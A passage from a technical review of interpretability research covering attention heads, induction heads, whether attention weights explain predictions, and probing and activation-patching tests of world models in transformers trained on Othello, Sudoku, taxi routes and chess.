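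Elhage and colleagues describe a head as two separable operations. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. The head's output for token i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector of token j, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and W is the product of the value and output matrices. Two heads could have identical attention weights and add completely different information, because their W could differ.

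In a one-layer model without feed-forward networks, both operations can be written as tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table gives the attention score for each pair of tokens. The other shows how attending to a token changes the probability of each possible next token. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token made that token more likely to come next.

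The separation also causes characteristic errors. For example, a head may learn to attend from *in* and from *at* back to *keep*, which helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the head copies the same information from *keep* in both cases, so if it raises the probability of *mind* and *bay*, it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models.

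Attention heads can also copy some features of a word without copying the whole token. In slightly larger models, researchers found heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronouns and verb forms.

### Heads for position and grammar

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) examined all 144 heads of BERT-base on Wikipedia text. Four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token on average, and five gave more than half to the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention over the whole passage, with at most about 10% on any one word, so their output is roughly an average of the words without their order. Heads in a single model can therefore range from tracking word order precisely to mostly ignoring it.

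Clark and colleagues looked for heads that follow grammar by treating the word with the largest attention weight as a head's prediction and comparing it with hand-parsed sentences. They trained no probe for this test. Because many grammatical relations link words a typical distance apart, they also calculated the accuracy of always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each relation, in percent.

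| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessor and noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The head for direct objects is striking because BERT was trained without grammatical labels and the distance from verb to object varies. But the table includes the relations on which heads did best. No single head was good at grammar in general, and for many relations the best head barely beat guessing the word at a fixed distance. A probe that combined the attention weights of all the heads with word vectors found 77% of the links, so the information is spread over many heads.

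Another head linked expressions that refer to the same person or thing, such as a pronoun and an earlier name. It linked an expression to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest earlier mention with the same main word was correct 52% of the time, and a simple system of hand-written rules was correct 69% of the time.

Clark and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show whether BERT needs these heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested this more directly in models that translate English into Russian, German and French. In the encoder, the part that processes the English sentence, they found three kinds of specialized head:

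- positional heads, which gave their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time
- syntactic heads, which linked verbs with their subjects or objects, for example, at least 10% more accurately than a fixed distance
- a head in the first layer that attended to the rarest words in the sentence

They then multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty for every number above zero. This tends to switch off the heads whose removal hurts translation least. Removing 38 of the English–Russian model's 48 encoder heads lowered its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, the score fell by 0.25 points with only four heads left. The positional and syntactic heads were switched off last.

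This is better evidence of use than accuracy alone, but the encoder kept training while heads were removed, so the remaining heads may have learned to do what the removed ones had done. The experiment therefore shows which heads are enough for a translation model to work, but not what each head did in the original model. Still, the most useful heads depended on where words were and how they were related.

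### Induction heads

An induction head completes a repeated pattern. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley". At the next "Mrs", a model with induction heads tends to predict "Dursley" again.

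The simplest version needs two heads in different layers. For a sequence "A B … A", they work as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from B to A and adds information about A to B's vector. B's vector now indicates both that the token is B and that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second A. This query matches the keys of tokens that came after an A, so the head attends to B.
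3. The head copies information about B to the position of the second A, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes the two operations in the second layer as matching, which uses the queries and keys, and copying. The head matches on information about the token before B but copies information about B itself.

The rule works even for random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it does not rely on memorized word pairs. It also depends on order. In "B A … A", B comes before the first A, not after it, so the rule gives no reason to predict B.

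Olsson and colleagues tested the two-step explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new kⱼ = g kⱼ + (1 − g) kⱼ₋₁

where g is a learned number between 0 and 1. This gives a one-layer model what the previous-token head normally provides. As predicted, one-layer models with this change became much better at using the earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models hardly did. Some models use another method. In GPT-2, there is evidence that an earlier head finds the first A and copies its position vector, and the induction head then attends one position further on.

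Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in the same passage to improve its predictions. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, while induction heads were forming. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token roughly one and a half times as much probability at the later position.

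Removing induction heads from small models that had no feed-forward networks eliminated almost all of this improvement. There were no such experiments for the largest models, where the evidence was mostly that induction heads appeared at the same time as the improvement. A third change, such as learning to combine layers, could have caused both.

Later work has challenged the broader claim. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt argue in a 2025 study (cited in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* by Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) that few-shot learning, or picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, depends mainly on other heads, called function vector heads. These heads carry information about which task to perform, such as giving the opposite of a word. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since doing well on such tasks is different from predicting the 500th token better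 than the 50th.

Some induction heads also match patterns that are not literal repetitions. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that attended from a translation to the corresponding next word in the original, even where the languages ordered their words differently. They tested another head on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. This head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also copied random tokens. These are a few selected examples, but they suggest that the same mechanism can match words by category or meaning if earlier layers have added that information to the vectors.

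### Copying tokens and copying words

Feucht and colleagues tested whether some heads copy whole words. They gave models a string of random tokens followed by a word such as *waxwing*, which the tokenizer splits into *w*, *ax* and *wing*, and then began to repeat the string. Just before the word should reappear, a head that copies one token at a time should make *w* more likely, while a head that copies the whole word should also make *ax* more likely one step later.

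To measure this for each head, Feucht and colleagues copied its output into a run on text whose first half was changed to leave nothing useful to copy, then checked whether the later token became more probable. The heads with the largest effect, which they call concept induction heads, were mostly different from the token induction heads that helped copy random single tokens. The concept induction heads' largest effects on the second of two random tokens were at least three times smaller, which suggests that they weren't copying just any list of tokens.

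The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B was about to repeat *windowpane*, which is split into *window*, *p* and *ane*, token heads attended to *window* and concept heads attended to *ane*. Earlier research had found that models tend to store information about a whole word at its last token.

Feucht and colleagues tested what the model needs each kind of head for by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over unrelated text. Each task gave the model a list of ten words, followed by a second list to complete. The table summarizes the results for Llama-2-7B.

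| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, opposites | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The model could still copy English words after either kind of damage because it could copy them by their tokens or by their meaning. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. For example, "in many cases have caught myself" became "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a single line that did the same thing.

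Another experiment tested whether the copied information was tied to one language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they instead inserted the outputs of function vector heads, the model translated the Japanese word into Italian.

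These results suggest that attention handles more than surface forms. The tokens for "child" in Spanish and Chinese have nothing in common, yet the same head outputs worked for both. This is close to the reuse that a concept requires. It doesn't show that the outputs refer to children, because a model could learn from text alone which words are translations of each other.

The two kinds of head were not always distinct, and some heads did both jobs. Removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B also made it worse at translation and at producing synonyms and opposites, and removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7B also made it worse at copying nonsense. Pythia had much less training than the other models, which may be why its two kinds of copying were less distinct. Even in Llama-2-7B, the separation was weaker for single-token words.

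### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Attention weights are easy to display as a map over a text, with the largest weights in the darkest colour. If a model classifies a film review as positive and *brilliant* is the darkest word, the map does not by itself show that *brilliant* produced the answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this inference, mostly on recurrent networks with a layer of attention rather than on transformers. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they asked whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights would change the prediction. They found that the weights did not consistently agree with the other measures.

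For the second question, they shuffled the attention weights among the words of a text, recalculated the output and recorded the median change over many shuffles. In many cases, one word had a large weight but shuffling hardly changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost the same, and often found them.

There were exceptions, such as a model that detected diabetes from medical notes. Shuffling its attention weights changed its positive predictions a great deal. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes were very reliable signs of the disease, so the prediction depended on attending to them.

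In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and treated each weight as if it could vary by itself. A trained model might never produce the shuffled weights for any text. Even if other weights would have led to the same answer, the original weights may still describe how the model reached it.

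A later study of many language tasks, described in *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), helps explain both results. It found that attention weights matched other measures of importance only where the prediction depended on those weights and attention did more than turn a signal up or down, as a gate does. A map of attention weights is therefore a reasonable first guess about what influenced a prediction, but researchers have to test it for each model and task.

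### What attention weights leave out

A head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so a large weight can have almost no effect if the value vector is short. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2, more than twice as long.

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. An even spread would give it about 1/64. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply, since the softmax forces the weights to add up to 1. In the head for direct objects, for example, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also found that changing the attention to the separator barely changes BERT's output.

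To correct for this, Feucht and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of the token's value vector before comparing heads. This gives a better estimate of how much a token contributes, but doesn't show what it contributes. In the *windowpane* example, a map of the weights would show the concept heads attending to the fragment *ane*, although they appear to copy the whole word. In any layer after the first, a token's vector can contain information from many other tokens, so attention to one position may bring in information from other positions.

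Heads also account for only part of what a layer does. The feed-forward networks can change or combine what the heads have brought together, and attention weights don't show this. Elhage and colleagues left these networks out of their analysis and call the omission a major weakness. In a model without them, one can record the attention weights from a run, hold them fixed, and write the output as a sum of contributions from the input tokens. Feed-forward networks make this impossible because their output is not a sum of the separate effects of their inputs.

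For the same reason, removing a head gives a less clear result in an ordinary transformer. The removal also changes the input to every later feed-forward network, so a drop in performance may partly reflect the head's interaction with those networks. If performance hardly changes, the head may still matter, because another head doing a similar job can hide the loss, as Olsson and colleagues point out.

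## Testing whether representations are used in models of games and maps

Transformers trained only on lists of game moves or driving directions can form an accurate internal record of the board or the streets, and researchers can change the model's next move by editing that record. The same models still fail on unfamiliar input, and what they have learned often doesn't carry over to new tasks. Training data also matters a great deal, since models trained on wandering taxi routes formed a good map of Manhattan, while those trained on efficient routes did not.

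### Why small worlds are useful

Researchers can check a language model's representation of a board game more easily than its representation of a novel, because nobody has a complete list of the facts a model should represent after each sentence of a novel. In a game, the moves so far determine the position, so researchers can calculate the true board and test whether a probe can read it from the activations. They can also work out which moves would be legal if one piece were different, which gives them an exact prediction to test when they change the model's representation of that piece.

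Games are also a good test of whether a model uses order. A move in Othello flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so playing the same moves in a different order can produce a different board position. A model that treated the moves as an unordered collection could not keep track of the game.

### Othello-GPT

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained two versions of a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Each token named the square where a player had put a piece. The transcripts contained no picture of the board, no rules and no colours. The researchers found that probes could recover the contents of the squares from the model's activations, and used networks with random weights as a baseline.

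Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes also work if they are trained to label stones as "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". This may be because a move is legal only if it traps the opponent's stones, so a model that represents the board as "mine" and "theirs" can apply the same rule to both players.

Both groups also changed an activation so that the probe would read a different position, for example one in which a stone had changed sides. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal in the edited position. If the model had ignored the edited information, it would have kept predicting moves that were legal on the real board. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, cite this as evidence that the model uses the linear directions to choose its moves and that they are not a side effect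 of training.

A 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong argued that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb rather than one general procedure. This could explain the model's errors in unusual positions. It is also compatible with the editing results, because a model can compute the board state with many separate rules and still use the result.

### How activation patching works

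The most common way to run such a test is activation patching, which transfers information from one run of a model to another:

1. Run the model on one input and record its activations.
2. Run it on a second input that differs in the property of interest.
3. Repeat the first run, but at one layer and token replace the activation, or part of it, with the one from the second run.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and compare the output with that of the original run.

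If the output changes to what the second input would call for, the later layers use something in the patched activation. Replacing the whole activation can show where in the model the information is, but it transfers everything else stored there too. A more specific test changes only one direction. If h₁ and h₂ are the two activations and w is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the patched activation is

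h₁ + (w·h₂ − w·h₁)w

For example, if h₁ is (2, 5), h₂ is (7, 1) and w is (1, 0), the patched activation is (7, 5). The 7 comes from the second run and the 5 from the first.

As with erasure, researchers compare the effect of the edit with the effects of same-size edits in random directions. They can also check whether the new output is the one they predicted.

### A model that solves Sudoku

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Most tokens name a cell and its digit, such as "row 3, column 5 is 9". Others mark the end of the clues, the start of a guess or the failure of a guess. The model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

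The researchers trained three kinds of linear probe on the activation at the token that ends the clues. A prediction from the second or third kind counted as correct only if every answer in a set was right.

| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit a cell contains | 81 | about 80% |
| Which digits could still go in a cell | 729 | 100% |
| Which digits a row, column or box already contains | 243 | 100% |

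The rules of Sudoku explain the pattern. A 9 can go in an empty cell only if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, so a linear probe can find the possible digits by combining three yes-or-no facts. It cannot find a cell's contents from those facts, because the 9s in the row, column and box may be in other cells.

The angles between the probes support this explanation. If each cell's probe for a given digit were the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for the row, column and box, the probes for two cells that shared only a row would have a cosine similarity of 1/3, and the probes for two cells that shared a row and a box would have a similarity of 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured average similarities of about 0.33 and 0.65 in these cases, and close to zero for cells with no row, column or box in common.

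They conclude that the model organizes the puzzle by its constraints rather than cell by cell. That seems right for the information at this token, but the cell contents are still available to the model. Attention can look up the clues in the input, and a linear probe may have missed contents encoded in another form.

To test whether the model uses the row, column and box directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 puzzles in which the model was about to put a digit in a cell. They patched the activation to indicate that the digit was already in the cell's row, column and box. At layer 4, the average logit for the placement fell from 16.8 to −7.9. The model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases.

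The 99% figure is limited evidence because the top prediction changed in at least 95% of cases at every layer, including early ones where the probes did not yet work well, and the test included no random edits for comparison. The drop in the score is more informative, since it was largest at layer 4, where the probes first became reliable. In 73% of cases at that layer, the new top prediction was a legal placement on the original board, so the edit usually changed the model's prediction without disrupting its ability to predict legal placements.

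The best evidence of use comes from 91 neurons in the last feed-forward network. Each becomes active when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of one cell's neurons with its average. The probability of the correct digit there fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose slightly. General damage to the model would probably have worsened its predictions for both cells.

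Similarly, disabling an attention head that covers columns 4 to 6 raised the scores of digits that would break the rules in those columns, but not elsewhere.

The directions for "this row contains a 9" also remained readable from the first step of a solution to the last. Because they are stable and the model combines them to find legal moves, they nearly meet the definition of a concept, at least within Sudoku.

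### A taxi model with an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as north or north-east. They built one training set from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from slightly varied shortest routes and a third from random walks through the streets.

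All the models passed the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted next turns were legal, 96–99% of their complete routes were valid, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argued that such tests are too easy. Their example is a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

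They proposed two stricter tests, compression and distinction. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that end in different situations and checks whether the continuations the model allows differ in the right way. A perfect map would score 1 on both tests.

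| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

They also tried to redraw the map from routes the models produced, adding false streets only when a route could not be explained without them. Even for the random-walk model, the redrawn map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To check whether scattered mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes, as often as the model made them. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

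Vafa and colleagues also tested the models on detours by replacing some of their turns with the legal turn the model rated least likely. When they replaced 1% of the turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 66%. At 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model was much more robust and still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced three quarters of its turns. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

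### Finding and editing the taxi's position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the same random-walk model and found a good map. They argue that a model can produce bad routes either because its map is bad or because it loses track of its position on a good one.

Researchers computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the model's activations over many visits and subtracting the average for all intersections. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they chose the intersection whose direction best matched the model's activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the intersections.

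They then tested whether the model uses this position:

1. They chose two intersections, each one move away from the same destination but in different compass directions.
2. They had the taxi arrive at the first.
3. At layer 11, they subtracted the first intersection's direction from the activation and added the second's.
4. They checked whether the next move would reach the destination from the second intersection.

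Beckmann and colleagues predicted the exact move the model would make after each edit. The model made that move in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they used the directions of random intersections and 0% without an edit. Matching an exact prediction is much stronger evidence than a change in the output alone.

Researchers also tested whether the model represents the streets connecting intersections. They inserted the direction representing one intersection into an otherwise averaged input, gave the model a move, and measured which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most afterwards. In 77% of cases, it was the direction for the intersection at the other end of the street. Probes trained to predict where each move would lead were right 89% of the time on intersections left out of training.

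The model tracks the current position using positions it represented at earlier tokens. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this information from rides of 27 to 34 moves, their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. A random edit of the same kind had no effect.

Another representation, called a goal compass, indicates the direction of the destination. Without it, nearly all moves were still legal, but the model reached only 23% of the most distant destinations instead of 94%. Making legal moves and reaching the destination therefore depend on partly separate representations.

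### Superposition and losing one's place

Activations with 1,600 numbers can hold at most 1,600 features if every feature has its own direction at right angles to all the others. A model can store more features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works best when few features are active at once, as in the taxi model, where the taxi is at only one intersection at a time. However, the overlap also causes interference, meaning that activating one feature partly activates others.

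The directions for Manhattan's intersections overlap a great deal. Most of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions, and each direction is on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. The cosine of that angle is about 0.67, so a signal of strength 500 for the true intersection also produces a reading of about 334 for its neighbour, a gap of 166. If the signal falls to 170, the neighbour's reading is 114 and the gap is only 56, which ordinary noise can overcome.

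Beckmann and colleagues traced the model's mistakes to such weak signals. The redrawn map came from trips with a median of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with 9 in training. On these trips, the signal became especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 5% of the total but led to 57% of the trips that left the street map.

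Many mistakes about position are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions. If the model confuses two of them, its next move is often still legal, and it can then recover its place from earlier positions.

The paper attributes the illegal moves mainly to interference between overlapping features, but its breakdown is more mixed. In about 25% of them, a wrong intersection with an overlapping direction became the most active. In another 24%, the true intersection was still the most active, but weaker signals for wrong ones made an illegal move more likely. In 29%, the position signal was so weak that the strongest wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the true one. Beckmann and colleagues don't attribute this last group to superposition, and it made up about half the failures in the detour test. A weak position signal is therefore a better general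 explanation than superposition alone.

The researchers also tried to repair the model by adding the direction that represents the true intersection after every move. The share of long trips that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63% to 72%. This shows that the rest of the model can use a clear position signal well. However, more than a quarter of the detours still failed, even though the researchers supplied the correct position at each step.

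### What remains of the original criticism

The reanalysis undermines the argument that a bad redrawn map means the model's internal map is also bad. It also shows that a low compression score can result from errors the model makes while continuing the routes. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the model represented the same, correct intersection at the end of both routes. This included the 94 pairs that failed the test, where the errors came later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

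However, the model with the good internal map was trained on random walks. The models trained on shortest routes did much worse on the same measures, shown here in percent.

| Measure | Shortest | Varied shortest | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7 | 17.1 | 99.6 |
| Intersections where editing the position usually worked | 14.9 | 16.9 | 94.0 |
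| Streets read by probes | 23.5 | 12.2 | 89.2 |
| Detour test passed | 0.0 | 0.2 | 63.1 |

For these two models, the original conclusion that their maps are poor still looks right. The shortest-path model also illustrates how a probe can mislead, since the directions that are best for reading a property may not be the ones the model uses. A trained linear probe could read the model's position 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged directions. But editing the position with the probe's directions worked in only 20.5% of trials, compared with 35.5% for the averaged directions.

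Part of the dispute is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues count a map as recovered only if the model allows every valid route and no invalid one. By that standard, the random-walk model fails regardless of what its activations contain. The standard is sensible for someone who wants directions, but it can't distinguish a model whose map is wrong from one that has lost track of its position on an accurate map.

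The reanalysis is a preprint from September 2026, and its detailed account of the failures covers one trained model. Other researchers will need to check whether the explanation holds for models trained differently.

There is more evidence for the effect of training data. Vafa and colleagues tested Li's two versions of Othello-GPT with detours. The version trained on synthetic games remained nearly perfect, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games, like shortest routes, leave out many possible sequences of moves.

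Training a model to predict more than one step ahead may help too, but it can introduce false links. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened a link from A to D, which never occurred in training. They report that tying predictions to the model's actual later activations reduces such shortcuts and gives more legal routes on the Manhattan data.

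### Whether the learned structure transfers

A model might use a representation only for the task it was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving trained models a small amount of data for a new task and observing how they generalized. If a model has learned to treat an Othello game as a board position, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, even in a new task.

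In one test, researchers assigned each Othello board position a random label, 0 or 1, briefly trained the model on some examples, and repeated this with many sets of labels. One score measures whether the model treats games that reach the same position alike, and the other measures whether it treats different positions differently. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

The trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same network without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves did not help the model use the board for new tasks. In some other types of network, training improved the first score but worsened the second.

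The trained models tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to write out the full board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar overlap between intersections with the same legal moves. But their model also represented individual intersections accurately, so grouping doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the finer distinctions.

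In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which follows from the two masses and the distance between them. They fitted a formula to the model's predictions for each of five sets of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. As a check, they gave another model the masses, positions and velocities directly, and the same procedure recovered the correct law.

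The orbit model could probably make its predictions without computing the gravitational force. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model can continue an ellipse from earlier positions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model can predict very well without understanding the causes.

The Othello transfer result is harder to reconcile with the editing experiments, though the two measure different things. Editing shows that the model uses its representation of the board to choose its next move, while the transfer test shows that a few examples of a new task don't lead it to rely on the same information. Both kinds of evidence matter for judging whether a system has a concept it can reuse across contexts, and Othello-GPT's representation of the board looks narrower than the editing results suggest.

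### Opponents that look for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 chess models by making them play against an opponent that tries to provoke illegal moves. At each turn, the opponent chooses the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

In ordinary test games, 99.75% to 99.98% of the moves made by models trained on the largest datasets were legal. But the opponent provoked an illegal move from every model in at least some games. Against a model trained to predict moves in 10 million random games, it succeeded in 97% of games, while an opponent playing random legal moves succeeded in 67%.

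A model trained on 16 million human games at first seemed more reliable, because the attack succeeded in just under 40% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model was staying close to familiar games. When they started games from positions reached by 60 random moves, the attack succeeded in 86% of them. This fits the taxi and Othello results, where training on purposeful behaviour left the models weak in unusual situations.

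Many models also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models have no abstract representation of the board that is independent of the game's length. A simpler possible explanation is that the models follow the design of GPT-2, so their learned position vectors for later tokens would have had no training. The models might therefore fail in longer games even if they represented the board perfectly.

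They also tested whether the board that a linear probe reads is related to the model's moves. An attack designed to make the probe misread the board was usually much weaker than the direct attack. When it provoked an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board the probe read. For the models with the most training data, only 2–19% of these moves would have been legal on that board. Training models to output the board alongside their moves hardly helped either.

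Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the chess models, the board states that probes extract have no causal role in predicting moves. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because their probes read only the last layer. By then, a model may already have computed the move and stopped using the board state. In the Sudoku model, the row, column and box directions had their largest effect at layer 4 of 8, and Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi's position most successfully at layer 11 of 48. Patching the chess models at earlier layers would be a better test.

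### What applies to language models

When a language model makes an error, the cause may be a missing representation, a signal that is too weak, or a later layer that doesn't use the information. Researchers usually can't tell which from the output alone. The taxi results also show that two models can do equally well on ordinary test questions even when only one of them has a good map.

Vafa and colleagues' tests have been extended to language models using puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed. Its score for this kind of consistency, called compression, was only 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier. The taxi reanalysis shows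 that a low compression score doesn't identify which part of a model is at fault.

The numbers measured in small worlds do not carry over to language models. Beckmann and colleagues could average activations for each of 4,516 known intersections, but there is no comparable list of everything a text can be about. The world they studied also has fixed rules, and each move has only one possible result. Beckmann and colleagues leave open what a model would need in more complex settings. A language model presumably has to store far more features than a model of Manhattan's streets, so interference could be a greater problem, but these experiments don't measure it.

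It is also unclear how far the lesson about training data applies to text. People write for a purpose and leave out what their readers already know, which makes text more like expert games than random walks. But a large collection of text describes the same facts in many ways, including mistakes and failed attempts, so it may cover its subject more thoroughly than shortest routes cover a city.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the taxi model has an internal structure that corresponds to the streets and that it uses this structure to navigate. They showed this for intersections and the connections between them. A probe could also read latitude and longitude from the model very accurately, but they did not test whether the model uses the distances those coordinates imply.

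Even if a map passes every such test, the tests might not show what it is about. As with English and English*, training on routes through an invented city with Manhattan's street plan could produce a model with exactly the same weights.

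## Changing representations inside large language models

Edits to the activations of ordinary language models show that the models use representations of sentence structure and of many concepts. These edits often fail, and a model may use a representation for one task but not another. Models also often fail to use meanings that a prompt has just defined, even when their activations reflect those meanings.

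### Agreement across other words

After "The athlete that the managers", the next verb should be plural, such as *like*, to agree with *managers*. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb should be singular, such as *does*, to agree with *athlete*, even though *managers* is still the nearest noun. To get both verbs right, a model needs some information about hierarchy (how one clause sits inside another) as well as word order.

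In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a small language model, Pythia-70M, that produce agreement. They call a connected set of such parts a circuit, and they built their circuits from the features that sparse autoencoders find in activations.

To measure how much a feature matters, they compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the log probability of *are* minus the log probability of *is*. Copying a feature's value from the plural run into the singular run changes m, and the size of the change shows the feature's influence on the verb. Running the model again for each of tens of thousands of features would take too long, so they estimated the change from the gradient:

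change in m ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a in the plural run − a in the singular run)

Here a is the feature's value. For more accuracy, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values.

They then kept the most influential features and replaced the rest of the model's activity, apart from its earliest layers, with averages. Fewer than 100 components preserved most of the model's performance on agreement. Circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 components to preserve half of the model's performance. Removing a few components of the feature circuits eliminated the model's ability to make verbs agree.

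For agreement across a relative clause, as in the second athlete example, Marks and colleagues examined a smaller circuit of 86 components. It had two routes. In one, features that detect the number of the main subject directly make matching verbs more likely. In the other, features that detect the start of a clause or phrase modifying the subject help move the number information to the end of that clause or phrase, where the model predicts the verb. This circuit accounted for 21% of the model's performance, so it describes only part of the mechanism.

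The same circuit overlapped heavily with the one for sentences that start like "The secretaries near the cars", where a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb. It overlapped less with the circuits for simple sentences and for verbs inside the relative clause. The model therefore seems to reuse one mechanism when either of two grammatically different structures separates the subject from the verb.

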